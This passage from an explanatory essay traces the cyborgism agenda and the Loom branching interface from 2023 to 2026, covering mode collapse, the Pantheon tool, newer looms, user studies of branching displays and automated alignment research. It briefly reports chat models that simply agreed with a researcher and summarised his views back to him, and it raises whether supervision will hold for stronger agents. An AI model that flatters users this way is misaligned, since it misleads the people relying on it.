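times faster. Even if the model does its share instantly, the limit is 1/(1 − p), because the person still has to do the rest. With half the work delegated, research can go at most twice as fast, and with 90% delegated, ten times. One critic would have been very surprised by a speed-up of even 50%. That speed-up requires the model to take over at least a third of the work.

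For Loom the limit is probably lower, because choosing among completions takes time. If the model takes over half the work but reading its completions takes 30% of the original time, the speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 1.25. One reply was that people should stay in the loop for as long as they can, even if full automation eventually outcompetes them. Another was that the same law limits the damage a cyborg with bad aims could do, since it can't improve itself faster than its human part allows. Kees had hoped for kinds of thinking that nobody could do before. Amdahl's law can't rule that out, but janus's testimony contains little sign of it.

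In the proposal itself, Kees wrote that its weakest link was that tools for alignment researchers would also help people who make AI more powerful. Alignment research was wordier and more philosophical, so a writing tool might help it more, but Kees didn't want to rely on that. Kees suggested avoiding public demonstrations and tools that work straight out of the box, and restricting access or stopping if the risk grew, but recognized that such barriers become less effective as the tools improve. The barriers didn't last long anyway, because the Python code was public and Loomsidian soon made branching easier. With so few users, the plugin is equally unlikely to have noticeably sped up AI development or alignment research.

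Other readers worried about the user. One, who had tracked branches with the version-control program git, described a state in which nothing separates the user's thoughts from the generated text. In that state a character's cruel remark can hurt, a gloomy text tends to get gloomier, and it is easy to lose sleep. janus knew the experience and had designed interfaces to encourage it. But janus also found that seeing many completions at once weakens the effect by showing how arbitrary each one is, since a character who despises the user in one branch may be friendly in another.

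This answer works better against a single hurtful sentence than against the habit. Someone who looks at a dozen completions and follows the most gripping one will get a more absorbing story than someone who takes the first one. janus admitted still being affected by completions that felt true, expected stronger models to be more enthralling, and advised only psychologically healthy and resilient people to take this up.

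The last objection concerned bias. Kees had written that companies train models to avoid offensive output because they fear bad headlines, and that alignment researchers needn't care. A commenter replied that a model that writes "Men are doctors; women are nurses" when no role calls for it has a flawed picture of the world, which matters to anyone who uses it to think. One answer from simulator theory is that the sentence is a prediction of what people write, and a different prompt would bring out a different author. But a researcher who explores a subject through completions sees what the training texts made likely, and if all twelve completions on the screen share a mistaken assumption, choosing among them won't remove it.

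## Chat models, agents and newer branching tools, 2023 to 2026

Training a base model to be a chat model tends to make its completions alike, which leaves a Loom user little to choose between. This loss of variety is called mode collapse. janus described it in 2022 in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which compares davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a version OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

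When janus entered the question "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there was no one answer. In most positions in the reply, one token had a very high probability, often above 99%. janus then asked davinci and text-davinci-002 for a random whole number between 0 and 100. davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. text-davinci-002 favoured 97. Across differently worded prompts, its top choice had a probability of roughly 10% to 70%, whereas an even spread would give each number about 1%. janus had the same problem with fiction when trying to generate stories about a lawyer whose client was a Google chatbot. The narrator kept walking out just as the plot was starting.

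### Why collapse blunts Loom

If a chat model follows one template in 95% of its completions, a screen of twelve completions will show only that template 54% of the time. The user will have to read 20 completions on average to find one that differs.

Editing the text doesn't reliably help either. janus changed words in the middle of the answer about bugs and let text-davinci-002 continue, always taking the most likely token. One edit said that some people believed in bugs because they mistook shadows for substance, but the answer still closed with exactly the same sentence as before, that it was up to the individual to decide. Most small edits barely changed the ending, though janus eventually found one that did. janus calls such endings attractors and found none in the base model. They are a more serious obstacle for Loom than a dull screen, because a Loom user steers the text through many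 small choices, which have little effect if the ending stays the same.

An obvious remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that flattens the model's probabilities before the program draws a token. At temperature T, a probability pᵢ becomes

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

In a hypothetical case, the most likely token has a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives share 0.5%, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the other 0.5%. At a temperature of 1.9, the most likely token falls to about 9%, the sensible alternatives together rise only to 1.6%, and the nonsensical tokens rise to 90%. janus saw much the same in practice. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and 1.9 soon produced word salad.

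Changing the prompt worked better. text-davinci-002 gave a fairly flat spread of random numbers when the prompt imitated a Python programming session, and including a few varied examples could also restore variety. Collapse was most likely with prompts that looked like questions or instructions, which most people type into a chat model.

janus at first blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training rewards the model for outputs that would rate highly. This turned out to be wrong for text-davinci-002. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on examples that included highly rated model outputs, and janus added a correction and an apology to the post. The observations about the model's behaviour stand, but they can't show what RLHF does. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* later reported that the effect was stronger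 in text-davinci-002 than under RLHF, and that some RLHF models even had more varied outputs than base models. Gwern's *Generative AI mode collapse* treats the loss of variety as a side effect of both kinds of training and mentions models that refuse to write poems without rhymes.

Newer chat models still tend to repeat themselves when given the same prompt many times. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked a model for a short biography of a made-up historical figure, and most of the figures were named Elara. They also asked for the name of a Greek god or goddess at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. The answer was consistently Zeus, and only the phrasing changed. These two prompts are striking examples, so they don't show how often chat models repeat themselves in general. Zeus is a reasonable answer for someone who wants one god, but a Loom user who generated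 twelve answers to that prompt would get Zeus in all of them.

### Which base models remain

A user who wants variety can go back to a base model, if one is available. At least one developer was still using gpt-4-base, the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4, in June 2026, but access to a model on a company's servers lasts only as long as the company allows. Downloadable models, such as the base versions of Llama 3, are safer in this respect. At two bytes per parameter, the version with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes, which a good home computer can manage, and the one with 405 billion takes up about 810 gigabytes.

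These models are also getting old, so for many purposes people now have to choose between a varied model and a capable one. In the previous section's invented example, a person kept the best of ten completions, and a base model with an average score of 5 beat a chat model with an average of 6 by about 7.3 to 6.8. If newer training raises the chat model's average to 7 without changing its spread, its best of ten scores about 7.8, and the base model's extra variety no longer makes up the difference.

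janus has meanwhile turned from base models to the character and welfare of chat models.

### Cyborgism after 2023

After ukc10014's newcomers' guide, the project's main product was a program for people who didn't want to adapt to a base model. Nicholas Kees and Sofia Vanhanen introduced it in 2024 in *Pantheon Interface*.

In Pantheon, the user types thoughts one at a time, as in a diary, and AI characters called daemons respond with questions and remarks intended to prompt new thoughts. The thoughts form a tree, so the user can go back and branch after a dead end. Each daemon is a chat model given a series of prompts. In response to the first, it typically lists many possible comments, and in response to later ones it narrows the list to the one the user sees. Daemons receive only the user's text, never their own earlier remarks or each other's.

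Kees and Vanhanen had planned a much larger role for base models. They found prompts that produced interesting characters, but base models are very sensitive to changes in style, and the characters' output became nonsense as soon as the model was given a user's notes, which looked nothing like the prompt. In the released version, a base model only predicts what the user will write next.

Pantheon therefore has a chat model choose among completions, a step that Loom leaves to the person. One early user read the daemons' discarded ideas and thought many were better than the ones they had chosen. The developers replied that they often felt the same. They had told the daemons to prefer surprising comments because mode collapse otherwise made the comments repetitive, but this led the daemons to discard useful questions for being obvious. The complaint is one person's impression, but it suggests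 that choosing among completions is difficult to automate even when the tool only has to produce a good question.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who works on mathematical and philosophical problems, made a related argument in April 2024 in *LLMs for Alignment Research*. Demski found chat models helpful for programming, where one can keep pointing out errors until the code works, but got only "garbage" on technical AI safety. The models agreed with whatever Demski said and summarised it back. Demski had run no systematic experiment, and noted that the difference might arise because these models help beginners most and Demski might be a worse programmer than safety researcher. The models Demski used, mainly versions of Claude before Claude 3, are now long out of date.

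Demski's essay argued that AI companies were biased towards autonomous systems, which take a request and deliver a result. Such systems are easier to imagine, and they appeal to the managers who control budgets. They are also easier to train because, for example, finished pictures are easier to collect than records of how artists work on them. Demski wanted engineers to build tools with safety researchers who had their own research to speed up. Otherwise, Demski feared, alignment research could come to consist only of using AI to speed up alignment research. One suggested tool would let a researcher highlight a flaw in a model's answer, choose a correction, and preview how it would change later answers. Demski and Kees both wanted the person to stay in charge, but Demski wanted the person to do this by teaching the model rather than leaving it alone.

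Few people seem to have taken up the cyborgism agenda or published work on it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, an annual list whose compilers spent about an hour on each entry, names janus and Kees but gives the number of full-time workers as a question mark. The previous year's estimate was about six. The only output it lists for 2024 is Pantheon. The 2025 edition, by Arb Research, has no entry for cyborgism among the agendas with published work that year. Its compilers caution that an omission is not strong evidence against anyone's relevance, and they concentrated on papers and blog posts rather than Discord servers and code on GitHub, where much of this community works. LessWrong, the forum where Kees and janus published the proposal, has a *Cyborgism* tag page, but it is still a stub, and several of the posts filed there are only loosely related.

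### Newer looms

People have nevertheless kept building looms. Recent ones include Tapestry Loom, which is for base models, and coloom, in which people and several models can write in one tree. *First Cloth* (2026) records coloom's first saved tree, from 9 June 2026. A developer named Clément wrote an opening in which a human and a machine sit at a loom, and gpt-4-base continued it twice. One branch became a romance, to which Claude then added a short closing remark. In the other, a boy helps the loom grow into a computer while an old woman becomes more distant, and the text breaks off at the length limit.

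coloom saves the author of each node and the probability of each token, and the figures for this fork show what a base model still offers. The most likely first token after Clément's opening was "working", with a probability of about 15%. The five most likely tokens together had only 36%. The sadder story began with "as", which had about 2% and was not among those five. In text-davinci-002's answer about bugs, by comparison, a single token often had more than 99%. This is one position in one text, and the tree has just four nodes, because it was a test of whether the program worked. It shows that the three kinds of author can share a tree, but says nothing about whether the sharing improves the writing.

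The saved authorship records could help answer the old question of whether the person or the model is steering in cyborgism. A researcher could measure how much of a finished path the person wrote. But a person who wrote nothing and chose every branch would score zero, so the records would also need to include the person's choices.

### Studies of people who see many outputs

University researchers with no stake in Loom have produced better evidence about branching interfaces, but neither of the two studies below tested Loom or alignment research.

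Reif and colleagues began by interviewing 13 researchers, ten of them doctoral students, who used language models for open-ended tasks. The interviewees considered single outputs misleading and often drew five to ten to get a feel for a prompt. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand. But they found long lists overwhelming, and one avoided the problem by setting the temperature to zero. They also had no agreed way to describe how varied a set of texts was. For example, it was unclear whether stories with different plots were similar if they were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. Some interviewees wanted less variety, because one inconsistent output in a multi-step system can disrupt all the later steps.

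The team then built GROVE, which draws many outputs from one prompt as a single graph. Words with similar meanings in different outputs merge into one node, and each output is a path through the nodes. Branches can rejoin, unlike in Loom's tree, because GROVE displays finished outputs that no model has to continue. Merging also creates paths that combine the start of one output with the end of another, so GROVE draws each real output as its own continuous line.

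In three online experiments, participants acted as game designers and judged descriptions of monsters and places. Each person used both the graph and a plain list of the same outputs.

| Task | People in the comparison | More accurate view | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say which of two sets is more diverse | 36 | Graph | 12 percentage points |
| Answer questions about 20 outputs from one prompt | 26 | List | 6 points |
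| Find differences between the outputs of two prompts | 40 | List | 10 points |

When the team described or showed the two views together, 80% of the written comments were positive. This supports using both in Loom, with an overview for noticing that the completions are all alike and a list for reading them closely before choosing one. The figures need some caution because 11 of the 47 people who began the first experiment and 18 of the 44 in the second did not complete both halves, often because they ran out of time, and those who remained may have coped better with the graph. More importantly for Loom, everyone saw many outputs in both conditions and no one had to write anything, so the experiments do not show whether either display is better than an ordinary chat.

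The second study, *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026), does include a chat. Its system branches at decisions instead of tokens. For the question "Should we fear death?", the first decision may be whether death is total annihilation or a transition to something else. The user picks an option at each decision until they reach an answer, and can then go back to see where another choice would have led. Before the user chooses, the system checks that the options at each decision are distinct and that none is missing, and repairs any that fail. This is a promising but incomplete way around mode collapse. The differences between branches no longer depend on luck in sampling, but a model that writes up every option may still write similar answers for different options.

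Fifteen people tried the system in three fields: philosophy, poetry and "AI alignment annotation" (the study's term). The philosophy group developed an essay with ChatGPT, then revised it after using the new system. The annotation group wrote instructions for how an assistant should answer a controversial or risky request, first after comparing four sample answers and again after working through a tree of decisions. This task collects people's views on how AI should behave, which is different from finding out how to make AI systems safe. Participants said the system made hidden decisions visible, encouraged them to explore, and helped them understand how the answers were related.

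However, all fifteen participants used the ordinary method first. Their revised essays might also have improved after another hour with ChatGPT, because a second session gave them more time to think about the same question. To separate the effect of the new system from that of the extra time, half the participants would have had to start with the new system, and even then fifteen people across three fields would be a very small sample. Still, the results agree with janus's long-standing claim that readers learn things about an answer from seeing alternatives that they would not learn from the answer alone.

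### Research by agents

While these tools stayed small, more people worked on getting AI systems to do alignment research themselves, the approach *Cyborgism* had argued against. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimates that OpenAI's agenda of automated alignment research had 10 to 50 full-time workers. But it lists only one output from that agenda for the year, the same number as for cyborgism. Arb Research found no named successor in 2025 to Superalignment, the OpenAI team that had led the work.

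Agents may do well when people choose the problem and can check the result, but badly when the task is to come up with a new idea. Demski's contrast between programming and safety theory suggests this, though it concerns chat models that are now old. If so, a cyborg ought to have an advantage in work that needs new ideas.

Finding out would take a direct comparison in which some researchers work on a problem with a branching tool, some use an ordinary chat, and some hand the same problem to an agent. None of the studies above made this comparison.

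In 2023, Kees expected companies to work on the weaknesses that made GPT a poor research assistant, such as its lack of goals and its incoherence over long texts, and they did. Kees also expected AI assistants to remain good only for narrow tasks until they did. Demski's experience in 2024 fits this second forecast, though one researcher's impression can't confirm it.

The more important forecast, that dangerous agents would follow soon after useful ones and leave little time to use the useful ones for alignment, has not been settled. Agents have become useful for programming without taking control from anyone, which people who favour automated alignment research can cite as evidence. But no one yet knows whether supervision will keep working on stronger agents.

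Kees warned that builders of tools for cyborgs would be tempted to automate the human's part, and this has happened on a small scale. Pantheon's daemons prune their own ideas. Claude built coloom's backend, which stores the tree and calls the models, in a day from a plan that Clément had drawn up with another version of Claude.
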